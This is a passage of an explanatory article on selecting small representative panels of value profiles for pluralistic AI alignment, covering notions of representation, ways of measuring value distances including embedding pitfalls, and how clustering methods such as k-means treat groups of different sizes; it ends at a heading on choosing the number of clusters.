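# Choosing a small panel of value profiles to represent a population

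## What a representative panel of values is

A representative panel of values is a small set of value profiles that represents a much larger population when a developer trains, tests or reports on an AI system. A *value profile* is a record of what one person, or one type of person, values. The population might be every adult in a country or the thousand people who answered a survey, and the panel might have three members or 150. Developers want such panels for *pluralistic alignment*, the branch of AI alignment research that tries to fit a system to people who disagree. The underlying problem is much older than AI. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the debate among statisticians over how a few can represent many to the late nineteenth century, and the debate in politics to even earlier.

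### Profiles, panels, weights and quotas

The simplest form of value profile is a list of ratings. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) asked 959 Americans to read 57 descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to themselves. Each description corresponds to one of 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The researchers averaged each respondent's ratings for each value, then expressed those averages relative to the respondent's overall average. The resulting 19 numbers show how much each value matters to that person relative to the others.

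A profile can also be a few lines of prose. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings, such as whether a text was toxic, and describe in prose the values that would explain them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the description.

A *reward function* is the kind of value profile closest to how chatbots are trained. It scores any AI response, giving higher scores to responses that suit the values in question. Developers commonly train a chatbot against a single reward function. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training it against several in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

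A *panel* is a set of k profiles that stands in for n people. Its members can be people, statements or reward functions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's panel consists of 152 of their 959 respondents, with the scores those people gave. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, built a panel of statements. They collected free-text opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and used a procedure that relies on a language model to distill these into five statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint on that topic. Halpern and colleagues' panel consists of reward functions, and the values that any one of them encodes may not be held by anyone in the population. They learn the functions from pooled comparisons, without knowing which annotator made which comparison, and infinitely many different mixtures of people could have produced the same pooled figures.

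Much of the evidence in this field concerns panels of statements or reward functions, and it does not automatically apply to panels of persons. A panel of statements can represent people's views on abortion very well but give a developer no information about the same people's views on privacy. A panel of reward functions can reproduce a population's answers without describing any individual person.

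Panel members may carry *weights*, which are nonnegative numbers w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1. A profile with weight 0.4 counts for 40% of the population. Without weights, each member counts for 1/k, which isn't quite neutral. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that under equal weights, splitting a perspective into two profiles can raise its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. Weights that follow population shares avoid this, provided that the profiles divide the population into non-overlapping groups and somebody has measured the shares.

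The *quota* is n/k, the size of a group entitled to one place on a panel of k. With 100 people and five statements, it is 20.

### What developers use panels for

The most obvious reason to use a panel in place of a population is that nobody can ask everyone about everything. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, stresses that there are too many issues as well as too many people. Qiu therefore treats the data behind AI alignment as a sample of person-issue pairs, each recording one person's preference on one issue, and compares the situation with juries, legislatures and company boards. In practice, annotators already stand in for a larger population, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose. Developers hire them to rank model outputs, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that their judgments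 become the "human preferences" that guide alignment.

Engineering constraints limit how many reward functions a panel can include. Halpern and colleagues note that a mixture with one function per annotator would match the population perfectly in principle, but its size would grow with the number of annotators, and developers see only scattered comparisons, never anyone's complete reward function. Their scheme also requires fine-tuning, storing and querying a separate language model for each function. They also favor a small mixture on principle, because a model tailored to each individual could reinforce that person's biases and produce echo chambers.

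Sometimes a panel has to be small because each option must be reviewed. In *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024) consider medical devices and self-driving cars, where a regulator must examine every *policy* (the rule by which a system acts) before anyone may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration took several years to authorise a full artificial pancreas, a device that monitors and controls glucose levels, so reviewing a separate version for each patient is not feasible. Ivanov and Ben-Porat train k policies for n users and give each user the policy that scores best on that user's reward function. Their method maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, which they acknowledge may distribute the rewards unfairly.

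Testing costs money too, which is why Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values. Some panels are also meant for people to read. An official who wants to know what the public thinks about abortion policy can read five statements, but not thousands of free-text answers.

Sorensen and colleagues found some encouraging evidence, from profiles of people, that a few profiles can carry enough information. They sorted raters into clusters, described each cluster with one written profile, and measured how much of the predictive information in the raters' own past answers the profiles kept. Two clusters kept 60% on a dataset of toxicity ratings and 51% on a dataset of US political opinions, and eight clusters predicted about as well as a separate profile for every rater. Clustering did much worse on hate speech and moral judgments, though it still kept at least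 a fifth of the information. The researchers suspect that political opinions gather around a few ideological positions and that moral judgments don't, but they cannot rule out that their method missed the right clusters.

Halpern and colleagues describe a system that consults every profile in the panel and either shows the user a range of answers or merges them into one. A system can instead answer from the profile that best fits the user's stated preference, in which case the weights play no part. Or it can draw a profile at random, in proportion to the weights, so that over many requests the mix of answers follows the mix in the population. Two developers who both ask for a "representative" panel may therefore want different panels if they plan to use them differently.

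### Three meanings of "represents"

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several views of representation in a 1967 book, and one of them, the *descriptive* view, closely fits value panels. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises it, representatives stand for people by resembling them, and the test is how accurate the resemblance is. Pitkin thought this a bad way to choose legislators, because she thought voters should choose them for what they do and that resemblance provides no way to hold them to account. The objection about accountability applies fully to value panels, since nobody can vote a profile out. The objection about what legislators do applies less, because a profile's only purpose is to resemble people.

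A developer has to decide in which respects a panel should resemble the population. Anders Kiaer, the statistician who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, hoped for an "approximate miniature" of the population, but Chasalow and Levy explain why no sample can be a miniature in every respect. Nobody can check every variable, and the sample would have to match the population on every combination of variables too. A perfect miniature would also have to contain a miniature of itself, and so on down to samples too small to represent anything.

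One option is to *match averages*. Take a list of questions with numerical answers, and write f(i) for person i's answer to one of them and f(pⱼ) for the answer of panel member pⱼ. The panel matches if, for every question on the list,

w₁f(p₁) + … + wₖf(pₖ) = (f(1) + … + f(n)) / n.

Yes-or-no questions fit the same formula if yes is scored as 1 and no as 0, because the average is then the share of people who say yes. One advantage of matching averages is that a developer can check the match against existing surveys. There is also a democratic argument for it. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, separates two jobs of a legislature, *deliberation* (working out what would be good, and for whom) and *aggregation* (settling real conflicts of interest by counting). Mansbridge argues that for aggregation, it is enough that power is exercised for each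 group in proportion to its numbers. A right-handed legislator who fears losing the next election will vote for left-handers' interests. By the same reasoning, nobody on the panel needs to resemble you, as long as the panel's averages match the population's.

A total can be correct even when the figures for the groups within it are wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups still gives the correct 50% overall but misses each group by 60 percentage points. A match on some questions also doesn't guarantee a match on others. Early statisticians tried to choose samples whose averages agreed with the known averages of the population, on the theory that correlated quantities would then match too. Chasalow and Levy repeat the textbook illustration that people whose left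 arms are of average length will have right arms of about average length. Most quantities are less closely correlated than arm lengths, and the statisticians ran into problems.

A panel can instead aim at *coverage*, so that everyone has someone close to them on it. If d(i) is the distance from person i to the nearest panel member, coverage means keeping d(i) small for every person, however unusual. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's selection leans this way, since they looked for profiles as different from one another as possible and did not try to reproduce how common each outlook is. The argument for coverage comes from Mansbridge's account of deliberation, in which a deliberating body should ideally include at least one voice for every group that could add relevant information or a new perspective. In theory one voice is enough, because an insight counts the same however many people repeat it. In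 *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argue that democracies can represent discourses as well as persons, and they sketch a "Chamber of Discourses", which is similar to a panel of statements.

Critics of descriptive representation ask whether redheads and left-handers need seats too. Mansbridge answers that left-handers should have a voice when their perspective bears on the decision, as it does in the design of surgical instruments, so coverage depends on the topic. Mansbridge also holds that a deliberating body should to some degree screen out useless or harmful views. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide which views those are. Coverage also fits poorly with equal weights, because a faction of 1% that gets one of five seats then counts for 20%.

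The remaining option is *proportional places*, which gives a group with shared values one place for each quota it fills. Mansbridge defends proportionality mainly for aggregation, as the legislative counterpart of "one person, one vote", but thinks that disadvantaged groups usually need it for deliberation as well. Some of the reasons concern living legislators, who need allies before they will voice a minority position and enough colleagues to sit on all the important committees. Another reason, that a single member cannot show the disagreements within a group, also applies to value profiles.

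Fish and colleagues use a version of proportionality in which each person has a claim to one statement that fits them well. They rejected letting a person's claim spread over several statements, because the panel would fill up with vague, inoffensive ones. They showed their five statements to a new sample of 100 US residents and matched each statement to 20 people. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated the fit below "well". The drawback of proportionality is that a group smaller than the quota has no claim to a place on the panel, however badly the panel fits it.

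Mansbridge also distinguishes a *microcosmic* assembly, which is a random sample of the electorate, from *selective* representation, which reserves places for particular groups that would otherwise fall short. The usual objection to a microcosmic assembly is that random citizens make less able lawmakers, but this doesn't apply to value profiles because they make no laws. The main objection to selective representation does apply. Mansbridge calls it essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential identity, and a panel with one profile labelled "women" and another labelled "pensioners" would invite that assumption. This is one reason many researchers group people by their answers and leave out demographic labels. Grouping by answers may also give better predictions, since Sorensen and colleagues' clusters explained raters' answers better than the best demographic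 grouping of similar size.

### The families of method

Clustering methods, of which k-means is the best known, place people in a space where distance represents disagreement and use the centre of each cluster as a profile. People's positions often come from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text. Proportional committee rules come from the theory of elections and use lists of the candidates each person accepts. The good ones guarantee *justified representation*, a minimum level of representation for any quota-sized group whose members all accept the same candidate. Hybrid methods use distances as clustering does, but also aim to ensure that no quota-sized group can name an unchosen centre that is closer to all its members than any chosen one. Random sampling draws the panel by lot, and survey weights then correct for the kinds of people who are under- or over-represented.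 Fitting methods start with known answer shares and search for a few weighted profiles that reproduce them.

### One hundred people on a line

These methods are easier to compare on a toy population of 100 people who differ only in how cautious they think an AI assistant should be with medical questions. On this scale, 0 means the assistant answers everything, and higher numbers mean more caution.

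| Position on the scale | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 |

A developer can use three profiles, each placed at a position people hold or anywhere in between. With 100 people, the quota is 100/3, or about 33.3, so a group needs at least 34 members to be entitled to a profile. The 40 people at 0 qualify on their own, as do the 40 at 2. The people at 20 and 40 total only 20, so they fall short even together. The average position is 6.8, which nobody holds.

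Which three would you pick?

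## Measuring how close two people's values are

Each of the 100 people on the line had a known position, so the distance between any two of them was the difference between their positions. With real people, a developer starts from votes, survey answers or paragraphs of text and has to convert these into distances before clustering. There are many ways to do that, and they often give different results for who is close to whom.

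### Votes and survey answers

Votes are the simplest input. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) compares US senators on 502 roll-call votes from 2015 to 2017. Each vote scores +1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 if the senator missed it. Multiplying two senators' scores on every vote and averaging the products gives

similarity = (agreements − disagreements) / number of votes,

which runs from −1 for complete opponents to +1 for complete allies. Two senators who agreed 400 times, disagreed 80 times and had at least one absence between them on the other 22 votes would score 320/502, or about 0.64. An absence adds nothing to the top of the fraction but still counts in the bottom, so a senator who is often away looks lukewarm towards everybody.

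Participants on online platforms don't vote on most statements. Polis is an open-source platform where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 128 statements but only about 32 votes per participant.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the platform turns such patchy records into a map. Each participant becomes a point with one coordinate per statement. Polis fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, which is a crude estimate, and then reduces the points to two dimensions. The filled-in averages pull people who voted little towards the centre of the map, so Polis multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted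 on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements ends up twice as far from the centre, because √(128/32) = 2. The developers settled on the square root as a compromise after testing, because C/Cₚ alone moved people too far based on their first few votes.

The compression step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the plane that minimises the total squared distance between the points and their projections onto it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that the designers of PCA did not have binary votes in mind, and asks whether minimising this total makes sense from a democratic standpoint. Doing so can hide disagreements. If only a handful of statements concern privacy, differences over privacy add little to the total, and the best plane may not reflect them. Two people who disagree only about privacy would then appear at nearly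 the same point.

Survey ratings work in much the same way, with one coordinate per question. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference between two people on each question, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Preparing the ratings for this calculation involves judgment. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for instance, expressed each respondent's scores relative to that respondent's own average. If two people's ratings differ only because one rates everything a point higher, the distance between them is then zero. That is sensible if the higher ratings are just a habit, but it would erase a real difference if that person cares more about everything.

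### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

People also express their values in free text, and a written value profile inferred from someone's ratings is text too. An embedding model turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand. Developers train the model to give similar lists to texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The individual numbers rarely have a readable meaning, so the useful information is in how two lists compare.

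The standard comparison is *cosine similarity*. For two embeddings a and b with d numbers each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If you picture each embedding as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many models output arrows of length 1. In that case the squared Euclidean distance between a and b is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so the most similar pair is also the closest pair, and a developer can hand the embeddings straight to a clustering algorithm.

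According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), seven of the eight types of task in MTEB, a common benchmark for embedding models, rely on similarity between embeddings. The paper objects that the usual definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about grants that differ only in whether extra funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This does little harm in a search engine, since anyone looking for news about the grants probably wants both sentences, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether two people agree.

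### Similar wording, opposite opinions

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies this problem on political text. It distinguishes *semantic similarity*, where two texts are close if they discuss the same things in similar words, from *preferential similarity*, where a text is close to a person if that person would agree with it. Methods that place a few centres among many people need preferential similarity, but ordinary embedding models mostly learn semantic similarity.

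Their opening example is a statement that "it should be legal" and that religion has "no place" in politics if people truly want to be free. They compare it with two rewrites. The *distractor* keeps the wording but reverses the opinion, changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The *match* keeps the opinion in new words, saying that true freedom requires secular legislation. The embedding model sentence-T5-XL gives the distractor a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the match only 0.82.

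To explain the error, Blair and colleagues suppose that on any given topic, only some directions in the embedding space carry a person's stance. Call these directions S. The remaining directions carry wording, style and other features that they call nuisance. Every embedding ψ is then the sum of a preference part ψ_S and a nuisance part ψ_⊥. Let a be a text that a person wrote, p a statement the person likes and n a statement the person likes less. Cosine similarity ranks the two statements correctly if the *margin* cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) is positive, and for arrows of length 1 the margin splits neatly in two:

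margin = Δ_S + Δ_T, where
Δ_S = ψ_S(a) · (ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n)) and
Δ_T = ψ_⊥(a) · (ψ_⊥(p) − ψ_⊥(n)).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Δ_S measures how much closer the preferred statement is in stance, and Δ_T measures how much closer it is in everything else. Cosine similarity adds the two. In the example, the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. If the preferred statement is closer in stance, Δ_S is positive, so Δ_T, the nuisance part, must be below −0.05.

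In everyday data, people who share an opinion also tend to share vocabulary, which makes cosine similarity look better than it is. Blair and colleagues took votes from Polis and Remesh, another deliberation platform, and sorted the statements each participant had voted on by their similarity to the participant's own text. Participants approved of the most similar fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. Either shared opinion or shared vocabulary could produce this pattern, so the researchers built cases in which the two conflict. They had the language model GPT-4o rewrite real participants' texts into 875 *hard triplets*, each with an original, a distractor and a match like those above.

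For comparison, they also tested the models on real choices from 11 datasets, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three datasets come from the surveys behind Fish and colleagues' work on generative social choice, three from Remesh and five from Polis. All of this evidence concerns how close a person is to a statement, rather than to another person. The table shows how often cosine similarity ranked the preferred text first; guessing would do so 50% of the time.

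| Embedding model | Real choices (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

With BGE-large, cosine similarity is higher for a person's opponent than for their ally in about 94% of hard triplets. The researchers designed these triplets to make wording misleading, so the figure does not estimate the error rate on real platforms. It is evidence about what cosine similarity relies on, and Blair and colleagues conclude that the measure's apparent accuracy on real choices comes almost entirely from features that are only correlated with preferences.

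The models did poorly on real choices. Sentence-T5-XL, the best of the 25 off-the-shelf models compared, got about one choice in three wrong. Newer models did no better. Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, got 60.5% right. These averages are less reliable than the total of 1.46 million comparisons suggests. A single Polis conversation, from Bowling Green, supplies 1.36 million of them, while four of the other Polis datasets have between 11 and 19 participants each and count just as much in the average.

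### Two repairs

Blair and colleagues first tried retraining the model on hard triplets. If the nuisance part has an adjustable weight λ, the margin becomes Δ_S + λΔ_T, and ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. Training penalises each triplet by log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is small when the model puts the right statement well ahead and large when it puts the wrong one ahead. They prove that if Δ_T favours the wrong statement on average, even with the preference parts held fixed, then every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected penalty than λ = 1. Training on such triplets therefore pushes the model to rely less on wording. Ordinary data provide little such pressure, because their Δ_T tends to favour the right statement.

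To create the training data, one language model wrote opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and another rewrote a sample of them as matches and distractors. None of this text came from the 11 test datasets. Training used only 750 triplets and took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers stopped training early because a model trained to the end would give wording a negative weight, treating different vocabulary as a sign of agreement.

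Tuning raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on real choices. It also raised BGE-large's accuracy on hard triplets from 6.3% to 32.8%. The tuned sentence-T5-XL ranked statements better than the untuned version for 52% of the 442 test participants and worse for 31%.

GPT-4o sorted 913 of the tuned model's remaining errors by cause. It attributed 61% to misleading wording and about 20% to participants writing too little to reveal their preference. No embedding model can make up for missing information, and the researchers suggest encouraging people to write more.

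The other repair needs votes on the topic in question. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL as it was and learned a linear map L from participants' votes, which reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. The map scores a statement x for the writer of text a by

−‖L(a) − L(x)‖²,

the negative squared distance between the two after mapping. In effect, the votes show which directions in the embedding space matter on this topic, and the map discards the rest. This reached 77.6% on real choices and 81.1% on hard triplets, even though the researchers fitted it to no hard triplets at all. In the opening example, the similarity of the match rises to 0.99 and that of the distractor falls to −0.74. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to overtake the tuned model on real choices. Learning the map on top of the tuned model gave 78.0% and 87.4%.

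Since a linear map of an unchanged model works this well, the embeddings must already contain the information about stance, but cosine similarity mixes it with everything else they encode. A developer who already has votes still needs the text, partly because the map can use it to place people and statements without votes. Blair and colleagues tested the map on participants whose votes they had not used to fit it.

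The test that comes closest to choosing a panel of people gave more modest results. On the three Remesh topics, Blair and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each participant's comments and grouped the participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters. If the distances reflect preferences, people should approve of comments from their own cluster more often than comments from other clusters. With the original embeddings, this gap in approval averaged 5.6 percentage points. Tuning raised it to 6.7 and the learned map to 6.6, though the map's improvement was not statistically significant. The gain was more than 30 points on hard triplets but only about one point in the clusters, perhaps because people rarely write anything like a hard triplet in real life.

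A further limitation, which Blair and colleagues acknowledge, is that the accuracy figures test whether a model ranks statements correctly *for one person*, not whether a distance of 0.3 means the same for two different people. This matters because clustering compares distances across people. Results from the abortion and chatbot surveys, where participants rated statements from 0 to 6, are somewhat reassuring. Across all participants in one abortion survey, the rank correlation between similarity and rating was 0.42 with the original embeddings and 0.72 with the learned map. In the chatbot survey, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.33.

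Blair and colleagues think preference embeddings can help people make sense of a debate and surface diverse views. They warn against treating an embedding as a perfect record of anyone's considered judgment or using one as a basis for binding decisions. A panel that sets the reward function of a widely used chatbot seems closer to a binding decision than to a tool for understanding a debate, because the people it represents cannot overrule it.

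### What a wrong distance does to a panel

Suppose 100 people each write a paragraph about whether the state should fund religious schools. Fifty are in favour and 50 against, and on each side 25 argue in terms of rights and 25 in terms of money. Suppose also that an embedding has two coordinates, stance (+1 or −1) and wording (+2 or −2), so wording counts for more. Two people who disagree but both write about rights are then at distance 2, while two people who agree but argue in different terms are at distance 4.

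A developer now wants two profiles and uses a clustering method that minimises the total squared distance from people to their cluster's centre. Dividing people by stance leaves everyone at distance 2 from their centre, for a total of 100 × 2² = 400. Dividing them by vocabulary leaves everyone at distance 1, for a total of 100 × 1² = 100. The method puts the rights people in one cluster and the money people in the other, with 25 supporters and 25 opponents in each. Both centres have a stance of 0, so both profiles on the panel are neutral, although nobody in the population is.

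Choosing a real person from each cluster doesn't solve the problem. The distances don't favour either camp, so each choice between the camps is effectively random, and half the time both profiles come from the same camp. The other camp's fifty people, enough to fill a whole quota, then have nobody on the panel. An audit that uses cosine similarity to measure how well the panel serves people could miss this, because it would have the same flaw.

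The example also shows that a repair need not be perfect. If the wording coordinates were ±w instead of ±2, dividing by stance would give an error of 100w², and dividing by vocabulary would still give an error of 100. The method therefore separates the camps correctly when w is below 1, even though wording still has some influence.

A group can also lose its claim to a profile if the distance measure separates people who agree. If three profiles represent 100 people, forty who share a view are entitled to one. But if half of them phrase the view in religious terms and half in legal terms, the embedding may show two separate groups of 20, each too small to fill a quota.

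### Questions and scales also set the distances

Votes and survey answers can be compared even when people would word their views differently. But they only measure disagreements that somebody asked about, and topics with more questions count for more. In a survey with 18 yes-or-no questions on economics and two on privacy, two people who agree on every economic question but neither privacy question give the same answer to 90% of the questions. Two people who agree about privacy but differ on three economic questions match on only 85%. The first pair therefore counts as closer, even if all four people care most about privacy.

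Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, measured how much the choice of statements can affect the results of a Belgian website that tells voters which party is closest to them. The parties and a random sample of 1,000 Belgians had responded to the same 50 statements. The researchers drew 500,000 random sets of 36 of these statements and, for each set, computed every respondent's closest party. Depending on the set, the Christian democratic alliance was the best match for between 5% and 32% of respondents.

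The parties in this experiment correspond to the fixed members of a panel, and the share of people closest to each party is the weight that member would get. One profile's weight therefore varied more than sixfold depending on the set of statements used, even though the people, their opinions and the panel stayed the same and any two sets had at least 22 statements in common. The extremes were rare. The alliance's average was 16%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so roughly two-thirds of the sets gave it between 12% and 20%. Careless choice of statements was not the cause, since political scientists from four universities had balanced the 50 statements by issue and direction.

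On Polis, the organisers write the first statements (a median of 23 in Gelauff's conversations) and participants add more. A formula then affects which statements people see, favouring those that draw agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. The formula also favours statements that already separate the groups on the map, so Polis measures divisions that appear early more thoroughly than others. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software bug gave every statement the same priority.

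When some topics have more questions than others, one remedy is to average the answers within each topic before computing distances. Poole and Jahanbakhsh averaged their ratings within each value, so that a value's influence did not depend on how many descriptions it had. The distances still depend on the choice of topics.

The scales of the questions also affect the measured distance between two people. If one question has answers from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 5, the largest possible squared difference is 10,000 on the first and 16 on the second, so the second has practically no effect. A common remedy is to divide the answers to each question by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) did this with a survey about the city budget of Austin, Texas, before clustering the respondents.

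Dividing by the standard deviation isn't neutral either, because it magnifies disagreement on questions where nearly everyone agrees. For a yes-or-no question scored 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when people split evenly and about 0.22 when they split 95 to 5. Two people who give different answers are therefore 2 units apart on the evenly split question and 4.6 units apart on the 95-to-5 question. A developer who wants to cover unusual outlooks may want this effect, but one who thinks a few of the rare answers were mistakes may not.

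Even the number of answer options can change who is closest to whom. In *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, Rosema and Louwerse (2016) recoded Dutch voters' answers from a 101-point scale to shorter scales. Some voters got a different best match, though those who mostly chose extreme answers were largely unaffected. The researchers describe the effects as small to moderate, but they tested only the loss of precision, and people might also answer differently when they see a shorter scale.

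The right measure also depends on what the points on a scale mean. Suppose a scale from −3 to +3 measures support for a new road. A person at +1 is equally far from a profile at +3 and a profile at −1. That is correct if the points stand for different sizes of road. But if there is only one possible road and the points record how strongly people feel about it, the person at +1 is on the same side as the profile at +3 and opposed to the profile at −1. *Directional* models handle this second case by multiplying the two positions instead of subtracting them, which gives +3 for the first profile and −1 for the second. Cosine similarity resembles these models because it compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths.

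The choice of model has large practical effects. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) applied several models to real answers from users of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch voting advice website, and found that most users would have received different advice under another model. In their later study of answer scales, Rosema and Louwerse recommend that such websites show a ranked list of parties and put less emphasis on the single best match. A developer choosing a panel could similarly compute it under several reasonable distances and check which profiles appear every time.

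## Clustering people and taking the centre of each cluster

The standard clustering methods use the centre of each cluster as a profile. When choosing three profiles for the 100 people on the line, they all put one among the 80 people at 0 and 2, one with the ten people at 20, and one with the ten at 40.

### How k-means works

Write xᵢ for person i's position, which can be a single number or a long list of coordinates, and c₁, …, cₖ for the centres. k-means looks for the centres that minimise the total squared distance from each person to the nearest centre:

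Σᵢ min(‖xᵢ − c₁‖², …, ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²).

Within any one group, the point with the smallest total squared distance to the members is their average position, or *centroid*. Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so software uses a shortcut. *On the stability of the Brazilian presidential regime* (2020), which groups members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies by how they voted, sets out the steps:

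1. Pick k people at random and use their positions as the first centres.
2. Assign everyone to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

Suppose the random draw picks people at 0, 2 and 40. The people at 20 are closest to the centre at 2, so that centre moves to 5.6, the average of the 40 people at 2 and the ten at 20. The people at 2 are now closer to the centre at 0 and join its cluster. The centres then move to 1, 20 and 40 and stay there. Eighty people are 1 away from their centre and the rest are on theirs, so the total squared distance is 80 × 1² = 80.

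Now suppose the draw picks people at 0, 2 and 20. The people at 40 join the centre at 20, which moves to 30. Everyone is then closest to their own centre, so the procedure stops, with a total of 20 × 10² = 2,000. The usual remedy for a bad start is to run k-means many times and keep the result with the lowest total, which here is 80. A developer who does this ends up with the panel in which 80 people share a profile at 1, a position none of them holds, while two groups of ten get a profile each.

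### k-medoids and k-center

k-medoids places centres only at the positions of real members, and it minimises total distance, not total *squared* distance. Each centre is then a *medoid*, the member whose total distance to the rest of the cluster is smallest. (Computer scientists call the objective k-median when the centres needn't be members.) k-center minimises the largest distance between anyone and their nearest centre, which makes it the purest form of coverage.

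| Method | Minimises | Best panel | Score | Best score with profiles at both 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | total squared distance | 1, 20, 40 | 80 | 2,000 |
| k-medoids | total distance | 0 or 2, 20, 40 | 80 | 180 |
| k-center | largest distance | 1, 20, 40 | 1 | 10 |

All three methods merge the two large groups. K-medoids is equally likely to place the shared profile at 0 or at 2, and either choice leaves the 40 people at the other position without a profile that matches theirs.

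The methods differ in how many people a group needs to get its own profile. If the groups at 20 and 40 shrank to four people each, k-medoids would give the groups at 0 and 2 separate profiles, because assigning the four people at 20 to the profile at 2 would add only 4 × 18 = 72 to the total distance. k-means would still merge the two large groups even if only one person were at 20 and one at 40. k-center ignores group size, so a single person who ticked the wrong box can determine a third of the panel.

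### Why distance outweighs headcount

Suppose a people stand at one point and b people at another, a distance d away. Making them share a centre adds

ab/(a + b) × d²

to the k-means total. For the two groups of 40, that is 20 × 2² = 80. For the two groups of ten, it is 5 × 20² = 2,000. The groups of ten have a quarter as many people, but the gap between them is ten times as wide, and squaring makes it count a hundred times as much. Nothing in any of the three objectives depends on how many people have a profile of their own. A panel scores well by reducing distances, and the easiest way to do that is often to place a profile next to a few people who are far from everyone else.

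A group of ten can also end up without its own profile. Suppose 30 people score 0 on a scale, 30 score 10, 30 score 20 and ten score 23. The best three k-means centres are 0, 10 and 20.75, because merging the ten with the people at 20 adds only 67.5 to the sum of squared distances, while merging any two of the larger groups would add at least 1,500. k-medoids and k-center also merge the ten with the people at 20. Even if more people joined the group at 23, k-means would not give it a separate profile, because merging it with the 30 people at 20 would always add less than 30 × 3² = 270. The shared centre would, however, move towards the growing group. The merger is harmless if three points on the scale make no practical difference, but it matters if the people at 20 want a warning attached to answers about drug doses and the people at 23 want no such answers at all.

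A group as large as every other group can also fail to get its own profile. In *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) imagine a city that will build three parks. A third of the residents live in a sprawling suburb, and the rest live in two dense districts that are equal in size, close to each other and far from the suburb. Minimising total distance, squared or not, gives the suburb two parks and makes the districts share one. A later section covers clustering methods that guarantee large groups better treatment.

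There is a reasonable case for the merged panel, though. If an assistant answers each user from the nearest profile, the panel at 1, 20 and 40 has a profile within one point of everyone, while a panel at 0, 2 and 30 leaves 20 people ten points away. The merged panel also matches the population's average if each profile is weighted by its cluster's share of the population, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.8. With k-means, the weighted average of the centres equals the population's average on any data. But if the developer leaves out the weights, the panel's average rises to 20.3, and a fifth of the population has two-thirds of the influence.

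### Choosing the number of clusters

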